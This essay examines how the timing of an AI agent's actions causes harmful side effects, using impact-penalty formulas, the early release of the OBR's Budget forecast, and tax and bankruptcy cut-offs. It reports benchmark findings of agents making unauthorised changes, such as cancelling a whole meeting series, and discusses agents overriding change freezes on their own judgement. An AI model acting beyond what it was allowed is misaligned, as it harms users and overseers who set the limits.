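# Timing as a source of side effects in agent actions

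## Side effects, impact penalties and calendars

A company tells an AI agent to restart a server that has become slow. The agent does so at once, on a Friday afternoon, while the server is running the payroll. The run stops halfway, and some of the staff aren't paid before the weekend. The same restart on the previous Tuesday would have caused two minutes of downtime and harmed no one.

Researchers in AI safety would call the halted payroll a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes and that its task did not require. Their usual examples involve an agent breaking something, but in this invented case an ordinary action causes trouble only because of the day it is taken. Routine technical work does interfere with real payrolls. International Business Times' *Workday Down?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a test of backup systems at Workday, whose software handles pay and timekeeping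 for other companies, disrupted live services and left some customers locked out. The test itself caused that disruption, not its date.

### Agents and the vase in the path

An AI agent pursues a goal by acting in the world, often through software tools, with limited human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, rates the risks of agents as higher than those of other AI systems because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, notes that chatbots mostly do harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can do harm directly. This difference matters for timing because a chatbot that recommends a restart leaves it to an administrator, who may remember that it is payday. When an agent performs the restart itself, that knowledge is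 missing unless someone supplies it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) popularized the standard example of a side effect, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that breaking the vase was unnecessary because the robot could have walked around it. By contrast, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are part of the task.

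This definition leaves open whether the change is bad. Amodei and colleagues say that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. They still expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, and a disturbance moves things away from that arrangement. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, count only the side effects that would remain if the agent found the best possible behaviour for its reward, which excludes accidents that happen while it is still learning. The payroll case still counts under this narrower definition if the agent's reward covers only a prompt restart, because an immediate restart is then the best behaviour on both Friday and Tuesday.

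A designer who thinks of the vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues observe that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or dent the walls, and that nobody can identify all such hazards beforehand. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment. The designer built the agent for the task and can usually anticipate what matters there, but the environmental part has to cover everything else, including all that should stay as it is. Philosophers and computer scientists have known a related difficulty, the frame problem, since 1969.

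Calendars make the list of forbidden actions hard to maintain as well as long. "Never restart the payroll server" would be a bad rule, since the server occasionally needs a restart and most days are fine for it. Each entry would need the dates when it applies, and somebody would have to keep them up to date.

Agents built on language models cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8 percent. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are a little dated.

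The rate was 22.1 percent when the object of the task was part of a series or a thread, and 9.4 percent when it stood by itself. So the same request can be safe in one situation and risky in another, and the date seems to be another circumstance of that sort. The benchmark records the tool, action, object and altered fields for every change, and whether the change reached outsiders, then compares the record with a list of what the user allowed. It does not record when the agent acted, so a restart that the company asked for would pass on any day of the month.

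### The penalty and its three parts

If designers cannot list the vases, they can try to discourage change in general. Most proposals for doing so start from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions one step at a time. The model has a set of actions and a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent does. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 3.5. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

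The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future. Suppose payroll runs on one working day in twenty, and the state includes neither the date nor any sign of the payroll. The model then assigns a restart the same one-in-twenty chance of going badly every day, which is correct on average but doesn't help an agent choose which day to restart.

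The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it by its result, which is the same as if someone had switched the agent off for that step. This is clear in a small simulated world, but Krakovna told AXRP that it is much less clear in the real world. One reason, from Amodei and colleagues, is that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Similarly, leaving the slow server alone is a no-op for the agent, but the server may crash by itself an hour later.

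An impact penalty, or impact regularizer, is a term that a designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals. In shortened notation it is:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R(s) is the reward that the agent actually receives in state s, and R_spec(s) is the reward that the designer specified for it.

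The penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline, b. The baseline is usually the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes penalising deviation from such a baseline as the typical approach in the side-effects literature. Proposals differ on when the inaction begins and how far ahead to follow it. In the full version of the formula, the baseline also depends on a time, t, but t counts steps since the agent started and does not give the calendar date, so step 40 could fall on an ordinary Tuesday or on the last day of the tax year.

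The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number. The simplest choice would be some distance between two descriptions of the world, though later proposals mostly measure which options the agent has closed off. The number depends heavily on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which is constant in one representation and constantly changing in another. Similarly, a description that lists machines only as "on" or "off" doesn't distinguish a server in the middle of a payroll run from an idle one.

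The scale λ sets how much a unit of deviation costs in units of reward. The vase shows how it works, with invented numbers. Say that crossing the room in a straight line earns 10 and breaks the vase, that going around it earns 9 because the trip takes longer, that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, and that λ is 3:

straight through: 10 − 3 · 1 = 7; around the vase: 9 − 3 · 0 = 9

The robot goes straight through without the penalty and goes around with it. Suppose that making an omelette also earns 10, and that breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. The cook ends up with 7, which is still better than the 0 for doing nothing, so the cook breaks the eggs. The penalty separates the two cases without any rule about vases or eggs, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer it to a flat prohibition.

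In this example any λ between 1 and 10 gives the right behaviour in both cases. Below 1 the vase breaks, and above 10 the omelette doesn't get made. The range is narrower in real tasks. Lindner and colleagues, citing earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, say it can be very small and hard to find safely. Designers commonly start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the steps are too coarse, they can go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

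A simpler limitation of λ for timing is that it has the same value in every state. Raising it increases the penalty for a restart on both Tuesday and Friday, so a designer who responds to the payroll accident this way gets an agent that is more reluctant to restart servers at any time.

### Institutional calendars

An institutional calendar is the set of dates, hours and periods to which an organisation, a market or a law attaches consequences. People set these dates and can move them, unlike the weather, which also makes some days better than others for a given job. Often nothing physical happens when one of these dates passes.

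In the United Kingdom the tax year for individuals ends on 5 April. If an agent sells a client's shares at a profit on 6 April instead of 5 April, the gain counts towards the next year's tax, even if the buyer and price are the same. Similarly, an agent that pays a large supplier on 31 March lowers the cash on the company's quarter-end balance sheet. If a bank loan requires a minimum cash balance at quarter-end, that payment could put the company in breach, while the same payment on 1 April would be harmless. Organisations may also forbid or restrict changes to their systems for a period, called a freeze. Many online shops would accept a small update to their checkout page in early November but refuse the same update in the last week of the month, when sales are highest and a fault would cost the most.

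US market hours are about to change. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and three other US exchanges are due to begin trading shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026, with a new overnight session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time, according to The News International's *Wall Street goes 23/5 from Dec 6* (2026). Alston & Bird's *Looking Ahead to Nasdaq’s Extended Trading Hours* (2026), a law firm's advice to listed companies, tells them to prepare for fewer buyers and sellers at night and larger swings in price. A large order can then move the price further at 2 a.m. than at noon. The main prices will still come from the session between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., according to *24-Hour Trading*, a note from the law firm Cooley. An agent that learned in November that Nasdaq is closed at 10 p.m. will be wrong a week into December.

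These examples fit poorly with the reasoning behind impact penalties, which is that larger disturbances tend to be worse. The sale is no larger on 5 April than on 6 April. Suppose that restarting the server earns 10, the deviation measure counts the 2 minutes of downtime, and λ is 1. The agent receives 8 whether it restarts the server on Tuesday or Friday, so it has no reason to wait.

That calculation uses a crude measure of how much an action changes the world. A better one might give the restart a higher penalty on Friday, when it does harm, than on Tuesday, when it does none. The day could affect the penalty if the state includes the date or the payroll run, if the baseline follows events far enough for the missing wages to appear, or if the deviation measure gives those wages some weight. A designer could also write payday into R_spec by hand, but that has the same problem as the list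 of vases.

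## What it means for an action to be harmful only because of when it happens

Write H(a, t) for the loss that results from doing action a at time t. The loss includes whatever goes wrong because the action comes late, since waiting would otherwise always look free. The timing harm of the action is then:

timing harm = H(a, t) − min H(a, t′)

Here t′ ranges over the other times when the agent could have taken the same action, so the formula gives the part of the loss that better timing would have avoided. If the result is negative, the agent already chose the best time, and the timing harm is zero.

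Suppose that the payroll server becomes slow on Friday afternoon and that the agent could restart it at any of three times, with these invented losses:

| Time of restart | Loss H | Timing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | 100, mostly from unpaid staff | 95 |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | 5, from four more hours of slow service | 0 |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 20, from a slow weekend | 15 |

The company loses 100 if the action happens at 4 p.m. and 5 at the best of these times, so the timing harm at 4 p.m. is 95. If the smallest possible loss is zero, all of the harm is timing harm. Breaking a vase causes the same loss on any day, so the timing harm is zero however valuable the vase was.

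The result depends on which times were really available. If a server crash at 5 p.m. would have ruined the payroll run anyway, waiting until 8 p.m. would have been no better, and the restart at 4 p.m. would have caused little or no timing harm. The formula also uses the losses that actually occur, which an agent can only estimate beforehand. An agent that restarts a server during a payroll run nobody could have expected still causes timing harm, but it's hard to blame the agent.

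### A Budget forecast, two hours early

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is an independent body that forecasts the British economy and public finances. On Budget day, the Chancellor (the finance minister) announces taxes and spending to Parliament, and the OBR publishes a forecast that includes details of the new policies. The forecast should appear when the Chancellor finishes speaking, but on 26 November 2025 people were reading it before the speech began.

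The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, later examined the server logs, and its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) presents them alongside the timeline from the OBR's own investigation. Between 11:30 and 11:35 a web developer began uploading documents to a draft area of the OBR's website, which everyone involved believed to be private. The first full download of the forecast came at 11:35:17. Reuters sent a news alert with figures from it at 11:41, when the file had been downloaded only 13 times. The developer renamed the file at 12:07, and the Chancellor spoke from 12:34 to 13:38. The NCSC counted 22,347 full downloads by the end of the speech. The OBR's investigators, who had fewer logs, had counted 43.

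The cause was a setting in the add-on that the website used to control who could download a file and when. Somebody had switched on an option that lets visitors open PDFs in their browser. According to the add-on's documentation, this option exposes the file's real address, so anyone with the address can bypass the controls. The address was also easy to guess because it followed the pattern of earlier forecasts, with the new month and year filled in (BBC, 2025). The NCSC found 520 requests with the same unusual browser signature, most of them 60 to 90 seconds apart, starting the afternoon before, so someone had very probably set up a program to try the address.

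The interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.500 to 4.419 percent within minutes and then climbed again, according to *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades* (Jackson, 2025). The OBR's investigators called the release the worst failure in its 15-year history, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The Treasury Committee's *Budget 2025* (2025), a transcript of evidence to members of Parliament, records an apology from the OBR for disrupting both the Budget speech and Prime Minister's Questions. The OBR has since changed how it publishes, and its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use the government's main website, GOV.UK, as well as its own.

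To apply the formula, let a be the upload of the file. At 11:30, the upload led to everything described above. At 13:38, the same upload to the same badly configured server would have harmed nobody, because the forecast was due to be public by then. Waiting until then would have caused some loss from lateness, since the OBR had 25 files to put online and Parliament was waiting for them. Nearly all of the harm was therefore timing harm.

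The leak required both the faulty setting and a confidential file on the server, so either a correct setting or a later upload would have prevented it. The add-on had been in place since January 2023 at the latest, but a setting that exposes the address of a public file does no damage.

The case also shows that to define H, we must decide whose losses count. When the interest rate on a bond falls, its price rises, so an early reader of the forecast could have bought bonds cheaply from somebody who hadn't seen it. We can't tell from web logs whether anyone did. If H set the buyer's gain against the seller's loss, the trade would count as harmless. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) takes the other view, that the secrecy rules exist to stop anyone from gaining a financial advantage through privileged information.

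### Delayed effects, wrong order and lateness

A delayed effect becomes visible some time after the action. Suppose an agent orders the wrong oil for a pump, and the pump seizes after 2,000 hours of use. There is no timing harm, because the same damage would have occurred if the agent had ordered the oil a week earlier or later. The early forecast, by contrast, caused a great deal of timing harm with hardly any delay. Timing harm can also be delayed, as when the staff discover only on Monday that Friday's restart stopped their pay.

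Harm from doing steps in the wrong order is harder to separate from harm caused by timing. An agent replacing an employee's laptop might wipe the old disk before trying to copy its files. The formula gives a positive number, because wiping the disk an hour later would have been harmless. But the files would still be lost if the agent moved the whole job to the following week and kept the steps in the same order. A reasonable test for timing is therefore whether moving the entire plan removes the harm. If the harm remains, the order was wrong. The OBR's upload counts as a case of timing, because the OBR could move its own work but not the Chancellor's speech.

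When an agent is merely late, the task itself loses its value. For example, an agent might be asked for figures for a ten o'clock meeting and send them at eleven. The formula counts this too, since the agent could have sent them at nine, but the only loss is what the user asked for, so it is a task failure rather than a side effect. Designers have long handled lateness with methods such as a reward that shrinks with every step. In the table above, the 15 for a restart on Monday measures this kind of lateness, while the 95 for Friday afternoon measures harm to staff who had no part in the request.

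### Four ways in which time changes the loss

A cut-off changes how somebody classifies an action. Many hotels let a guest cancel for free until 6 p.m. on the day before and charge for one night if the guest cancels later. A guest who cancels at 6:01 presses the same button as one who cancels at 5:59 and leaves the hotel with the same empty room. The fee applies from the cut-off and doesn't grow, so an agent that has missed the cut-off gains nothing by waiting longer. The end of a tax year works similarly.

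In other cases, a rule forbids an action only for a set period. HM Treasury bans the early release of the core of the Budget, including the forecasts and individual tax rates. A press officer who tells a journalist about a new tax rate on the eve of the Budget faces a charge of misconduct, but can discuss it freely the day after the Budget. Freezes on changes to computer systems work the same way. Waiting helps in these cases, provided the agent knows when the period ends.

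Timing also matters when safeguards are weak, even if no rule specifies a time. A faulty update does more damage at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. if the engineers who could reverse it are asleep. Large share orders can also do more damage at night. The OBR had a similar problem at 11:53, when its staff tried to take down the file and then the whole website but struggled because heavy traffic had overloaded it. On a quiet day they might have managed it within a minute or two. Even after the developer renamed the file, servers elsewhere that kept copies to speed up the site continued to serve some of them until 16:16.

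Finally, a window can depend on an event that may not have happened yet. MNI's *OBR Apologises; Chancellor Cutting Fiscal Rules Eval To Yearly* reproduces the apology the OBR posted that day, in which it promised to release the forecast "when the Chancellor has finished her speech". A timer set for 13:30 would have published the forecast eight minutes too soon, and would have published it even if Parliament had postponed the speech.

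These differences affect what an agent has to know. For a cut-off or a forbidden period, an accurate clock and a list of dates are usually enough. To recognize when protection is thin, the agent needs some knowledge of who is on duty or how busy a system is. When the window depends on another event, the agent has to find out whether that event has happened, which it can't determine from a list of dates made in advance.

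### Whether it is still the same act

The formula assumes that an agent can do the same thing at two different times. One could object that these are two different acts. For example, putting the forecast online at 11:35 instead of 13:38 is a leak rather than a publication, and few people would describe a leak as the right act done too early.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas took from Cicero a list of seven circumstances of an act: who, what, where, by what aids, why, how and when. *The circumstances of human acts*, New Advent's English text of this part of his *Summa Theologiae*, defines a circumstance as something outside the substance of an act that still touches it, as time and place do by measuring it. On this view, a theft on Monday and a theft on Tuesday are the same kind of act, so they can differ only in a circumstance, which is when they happen.

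Aquinas then argues, in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, that a circumstance can change the moral kind of an act if reason makes a special demand about that circumstance. Stealing from a sacred place is sacrilege as well as theft, because reason demands that nobody harm a sacred place. The amount stolen, by contrast, makes a theft better or worse without changing its kind, because the amount matters only if the thing belongs to somebody else. His example concerns place, but he adds that reason can also make demands about time. He also holds that any circumstance that makes a good act bad changes its kind.

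Aquinas would probably side with the objection in the OBR case, where there was a special requirement about timing, and in cases involving other forbidden periods. Thin protection seems more like the amount stolen in a theft, because a careless update is careless at any hour and the timing only makes the results worse.

We can reply by accepting this as a moral classification while holding fixed what the agent physically does. Aquinas leaves room for this when he says that adultery and intercourse within marriage differ in moral kind but not as regards reproduction, because either can produce a child. Likewise, an upload at 11:30 and one at 13:38 can involve the same file, server and keystrokes. The point is easy to make precise for a software agent, because its actions are commands and the same command can run at either time. "Leak the Budget" is not a suitable description of a, because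 it already includes a judgment about the timing.

Some actions are hard to treat this way. A command to book a table for tonight refers to a different night if it is given tomorrow. Someone then has to judge whether booking a table for tomorrow night is the same action, and the formula doesn't help with that judgement.

### Time as one more state variable

In a Markov decision process, time formally needs no separate treatment if the state includes the date and the hour. A restart on Friday is then the same action in a different state, like braking on ice instead of on a dry road. H(a, t) becomes a special case of a loss that depends on the action and the state, and a method that can handle states in general can handle states that include a clock.

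Unlike a driver who can't change an icy road, an agent can often avoid harm that depends on the date by waiting. Waiting helps only when the action would be too early, because an agent that has missed a cut-off can't go back.

Dates also don't repeat, so a driving agent may brake on ice thousands of times in training but encounter 26 November 2025 only once. It can learn about timing from experience only if the state describes time in terms that recur, such as the day of the week or the number of hours until payday. Someone has to choose those terms, and a designer who hasn't thought of payday won't include it. A clock also leaves out the institutional calendar, so an agent that knows it is 11:35 on 26 November still can't tell from the clock that the Chancellor has yet to speak.

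*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether anyone can reverse them, whether the agent can avoid them, how often they occur, whether they occur with certainty or by chance, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they prevent the agent from finishing its task. Timing is not one of these properties. The survey does note that the side effects of recommender and decision-support systems "may not be immediate", but this refers to delayed effects rather than to harm that depends on when the agent acts. The survey compares ten methods by the same seven properties, so the comparison can't show which methods would take the date of an action into account.

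Some of these properties could cover timing. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect deterministic if it always occurs once certain preconditions hold, and a date could be one of those preconditions. An agent without a calendar would then see the harm from a payroll-day restart as random, while an agent with one would see it as certain. The survey treats determinism as a property of the side effect, but here it depends on what the agent knows. Whether the agent can avoid the harm also depends on its knowledge, since it can do so by waiting only if it knows which day to wait for. An eighth property, for whether an effect occurs at all times or only at some, would at least prompt designers to consider timing.

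### Breaking a rule without doing harm

In March 2025 the same setting had exposed the OBR's previous forecast. The NCSC found 16 early requests for it, all between 12:38 and 12:49, while the Chancellor was giving the Spring Statement, a smaller annual update. Reuters began publishing alerts at 12:44, but HM Treasury found no evidence that its staff, the OBR or other news organisations noticed them, possibly because the Chancellor was already speaking. The OBR's investigators, who knew of only one early access, saw no sign that anyone had acted on it.

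This leak and the one in November form an imperfect natural experiment on timing. The organisation, the flaw and the type of document were the same, but the Budget is the bigger occasion, and thousands of people read the November forecast early. Still, the leak during the speech seems to have done little or no harm, while the leak an hour before the speech led to the departure of the OBR's chair.

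If there was no loss in March, there was no timing harm either. The forecast still became available before the Chancellor had finished, which broke the rules. A formula that measures only losses misses this breach, and it also misses an agent that changes a system during a freeze and happens to break nothing.

Counting the risk of harm as a loss might bring the breach into H. That captures part of what was wrong in March, because the flaw that went unnoticed then did serious damage eight months later. But it misses that other people rely on the rule. Engineers who know that a freeze is in force will not look for a recent change when something fails, since there shouldn't have been any. They may also have sent home the staff who could reverse one. An agent that decides for itself that its change is safe takes that decision away from the people who set the freeze, even if it is right.

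It seems better to record harm and breach separately. HM Treasury does something like this when it says it will treat any breach of its early-release rules as serious or gross misconduct, whether or not markets move. The payroll restart would be recorded as harm without a breach, since no rule forbade it but some staff went without pay for the weekend.

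## How tax years, quarter-ends and market hours change what an action does

Tax offices, courts and stock exchanges set exact dates and sums of money for ordinary actions, so in finance we can often calculate the harm from a badly timed action using real rules instead of invented losses.

### A share sale one day early

In the United States, the tax on a profitable share sale depends on how long the seller has owned the shares. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls the profit a long-term gain if the seller held the shares for more than one year, and a short-term gain otherwise. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*, the count generally starts on the day after the purchase and includes the day of the sale.

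Suppose a client bought shares for $100,000 on Monday 10 March 2025, and a year later they are worth $150,000. The holding period starts on 11 March 2025, so a sale on Tuesday 10 March 2026 comes after exactly one year. The law requires more than one year, so the first day late enough to sell is Wednesday 11 March.

Short-term gains bear the same rates as ordinary income. For 2026, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) gives a rate of 35 percent on a single person's taxable income between $256,225 and $640,600. The rate on long-term gains is 15 percent for a single person whose taxable income is above $49,450 and no higher than $545,500. If the client is single and has $300,000 of other taxable income, the whole gain of $50,000 falls within both ranges:

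| Day of sale | Type of gain | Rate | Tax on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 March 2026 | short-term | 35% | $17,500 |
| Wednesday 11 March 2026 | long-term | 15% | $7,500 |

If the share price stays the same, the timing harm of selling on Tuesday is $10,000. People with high incomes also pay a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, as the IRS's *Ten Facts That You Should Know about Capital Gains and Losses* explains. This adds $1,900 on either day, so the difference stays the same.

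The price may change overnight. Leaving the 3.8 percent tax aside, a sale on Tuesday leaves the client with $132,500. A sale on Wednesday at a price P leaves P − 0.15 · (P − 100,000), which comes to $132,500 when P is about $138,235. The shares could therefore fall by 7.8 percent overnight before waiting would leave the client worse off. That is a large fall for one night, so an agent with no special reason to sell on Tuesday should wait. The same sale in April 2025 is a much harder decision, because shares can easily fall by 8 percent in eleven months.

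The one-year mark is a cut-off like a hotel's cancellation deadline, except that waiting until after it saves the client money. It depends on the day of purchase, so it appears in no public calendar, and a client who bought the shares in five instalments has five of them. The saving also depends on the client's income. A client filing as single with $150,000 of other taxable income would pay 24 percent on the short-term gain, so selling a day early would add $4,500 in tax instead of $10,000.

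The government gains what the client loses in extra tax, but an agent working for the client should still count the client's loss. Selling the shares as instructed doesn't require losing $10,000 of the proceeds to tax, and few clients would think to tell the agent to avoid that loss.

### Two trades too close together

The tax year for most Americans ends on 31 December. Investors often sell some shares at a loss before then to reduce the tax on their gains for the year. Under the U.S. Code section *Loss from wash sales of stock or securities*, they can't deduct the loss if they also buy the same or nearly identical shares within 30 days before or after the sale.

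The wash-sale rule is meant to stop investors from selling shares, buying them back at once and recording a tax benefit while owning exactly what they owned before (KPMG, 2022). The first rules against this practice date from 1921.

Suppose an agent sells a client's shares for $30,000 on Monday 2 November 2026. The client paid $40,000 for them, and the agent wants to set the $10,000 loss against a short-term gain of the same size, which would save $3,500 in tax at 35 percent. Two weeks later, an automatic savings plan buys the same number of the same shares for $31,000. Neither trade would cause trouble alone, but because both happen, the client loses the deduction and owes $3,500 more in tax for 2026. The client would have kept the deduction if the savings plan had bought the shares on 3 December or later.

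The client can still use the loss later by adding it to the cost of the new shares. For tax purposes, the shares then cost $41,000 instead of $31,000, so a later sale produces a smaller gain. How much of the $3,500 this recovers depends on when the client sells. If the loss reduces a long-term gain taxed at 15 percent, it saves only $1,500, and the harm from the timing is about $2,000 plus the cost of waiting.

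Day 30 and day 31 differ as the two sides of any cut-off do. But the agent's sale set the period, so nobody could have entered these dates in a calendar in advance. The period also includes days before the sale, so buying extra shares on 5 October would already have spoiled the deduction for a sale on 2 November.

Wash sales also expose a gap in the test for separating bad timing from steps in the wrong order, which checks whether moving the entire plan removes the harm. If the client makes both trades a month later, they are still two weeks apart, and the client still loses the deduction. By that test the order must be wrong, but swapping the trades doesn't help either, because the harm comes from how close together they are. The formula can account for this if we apply it to one trade and hold the other fixed. The purchase on 16 November then has a positive timing harm, and a purchase on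 3 December has none.

An agent can foresee the problem only if it keeps a record of its recent trades, and even that may not be enough. As the tax blog Taxgirl points out, a purchase by the investor's spouse, or by a company the investor controls, also counts. An agent with access to one account could follow the rule there, and the investor could still lose the deduction because of a trade in another account.

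### A payment that a later bankruptcy can undo

When a company goes bankrupt, a trustee collects what it owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors. Under the U.S. Code (2024), the trustee can also reclaim a payment the company made to a creditor for an existing debt if the company was insolvent at the time and filed for bankruptcy within the next 90 days. According to notes on the law at CustomsMobile, the payment must also have given the creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation. The period extends to a year if the creditor is an insider, such as a director.

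One purpose, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual*, is to discourage creditors from dismembering the debtor. If creditors could keep whatever they collected in the last weeks, each would have a reason to take what it could from a struggling company, which might cause the company to fail.

Suppose that on 2 June 2026 an agent in a company's accounts department pays a supplier $80,000 for May's deliveries. If the company files for bankruptcy on 31 August, exactly 90 days later, the trustee can demand the money back, but if it files on 1 September, the supplier keeps it. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists two real cases decided by this cutoff. In one, a county tax office kept a payment because it fell outside the 90 days, and in the other, a marine contractor had to return a payment that fell within them.

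If the supplier returns the $80,000, it becomes an ordinary creditor again. Suppose these creditors eventually receive ten cents on the dollar, so the supplier gets $8,000 and loses $72,000. If the company files on 31 August, a payment on 1 June would have been safe, so under the formula a single day accounts for $72,000 of timing harm. A later payment wouldn't have helped, because it would have been closer to the filing.

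Here the window depends on another event, which comes up to three months after the action. With the Budget forecast, the agent could at least have checked whether the Chancellor had finished speaking. In this case it could not have found the date in any calendar, and on 2 June the directors themselves may not have thought about bankruptcy.

When it pays, the agent can still see that the invoice is for an existing debt and check whether the supplier is an insider. If it has access to the accounts, it can also estimate roughly whether the company owes more than it owns. It shouldn't rely on a generous reading of those accounts, because under another part of the same section of the U.S. Code, courts will later presume that the company was insolvent during the 90 days. The agent can't know whether the company will file within 90 days, so the expected loss is the right measure of its decision.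 The supplier's expected loss is $1,440 if the chance of a filing in that period is 2 percent, and $36,000 if it is 50 percent.

In a healthy company, the agent should pay bills when they fall due. Even if the company later fails, the law's exception for payments made in the ordinary course of business protects many routine payments from being reclaimed. But if a struggling company's agent pays a favoured supplier early, the supplier may have to return the money. The supplier's own agent can guard against this by asking for payment before delivery, because there is then no existing debt for the payment to settle.

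### Fund prices on the last day of the quarter

A mutual fund pools investors' money and buys shares with it. At the end of each trading day, the fund calculates its price from the closing prices of the shares it holds, and investors join or leave the fund at that price.

Fund managers can improve their results for a quarter or a year by pushing up the price of a stock they already own just before the period ends. Suppose a fund owns a million shares of a small company at $20 each. In the last minutes of the quarter, the manager buys 5,000 more and pushes the closing price up to $20.20. The purchase costs about $100,000 and raises the recorded value of the fund's existing shares by $200,000. The price will probably fall back the next day, but that fall counts towards the next quarter. Regulators regard the practice as illegal.

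Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*, looked for signs of it in the prices of US funds. They took daily indices for nine types of fund from July 1992 to July 2000 and subtracted the return on funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then estimated how far this difference departed from normal around the ends of months, quarters and years. The effect was strongest in funds that buy small, fast-growing companies:

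| Period that ends | Last trading day | Next trading day |
|---|---|---|
| Year | +1.74% | −0.96% |
| Other quarters | +0.87% | −0.83% |
| Other months | +0.28% | +0.06% |

In funds that buy large companies, the year-end rise was between 0.25 and 0.37 percent. The difference from small-company funds fits the explanation, since small companies' shares trade less and their prices are easier to move. A separate set of 2,829 funds, with data from 1985 to 1997, showed a similar pattern. On the last day of the year 80 percent of the funds beat the S&P 500, but only 37 percent did on the next trading day.

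The tax selling described above and other year-end events could also move prices, but they can't explain why the same rise and fall appeared in March, June and September. Regular monthly saving can't explain it either, because there was little sign of the pattern at the ends of other months.

Carhart and colleagues also found that shares of the smallest companies gained more than 1 percent in the last half-hour of the year and 0.26 percent in the last half-hour of other quarters. Trading peaked in the last five minutes, when it was 27 percent above normal at year-end and 16 percent above at other quarter-ends.

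Carhart and colleagues found that the pattern was strongest among funds that were already doing very well. The top 5 percent rose by an average of 1.11 percent on the last day of the year, compared with 0.62 percent for the others. New investors are especially drawn to the very best funds, so moving up a few places near the top of the ranking brings in more money than moving up in the middle. The study found no sign that the pattern came from managers who were just behind the S&P 500 and wanted to finish ahead of it. If it had, unusually many funds would have ended the year slightly above the index and unusually few slightly below. In 14 years of data, 74 funds finished 0.1 percentage points above the index and 86 finished 0.1 points below.

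The researchers couldn't see which managers placed which orders, so the evidence is indirect. But they found that shares held by the best-performing funds rose and fell back about half a percentage point more than other shares of similar size and recent performance. Together with the timing within the day, this makes a strong case that some managers were pushing prices up. The data are more than 25 years old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

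The end of the quarter determines which period a fund manager's gain counts toward. An investor has no such cut-off but can lose money because of the manager's. Suppose an agent puts $10,000 of a client's savings into a small-company growth fund on the last day of every month. On the historical average, its 31 December purchase would lose about $96 against the index the next day. Carhart and colleagues mention that this is a real problem for automatic investment plans, which commonly buy at month-end. An agent that knows all of its client's deadlines would still miss this one, because it is the fund manager's.

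Banks can have a similar incentive. Regulators require them to hold capital in proportion to their assets, and where the official ratio is calculated from the balance sheet on the last day of the quarter, a bank looks safer if it has fewer assets that day. A bank with $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a ratio of 5 percent. If it lets $10 billion of overnight lending lapse on 31 March, repays the borrowing that funded it, and starts again on 1 April, it reports about 5.6 percent. A company that needs to borrow overnight on 31 March could then find fewer lenders and a higher interest rate. An agent that manages the company's cash might avoid this by borrowing for a week on 27 March, even though overnight borrowing would do on most days.

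### The pound at seven minutes past midnight

On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar in less than a minute, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. The fall came just after midnight in London and just after eight in the morning in Tokyo. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), an investigation by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, treats the time of day as a significant factor.

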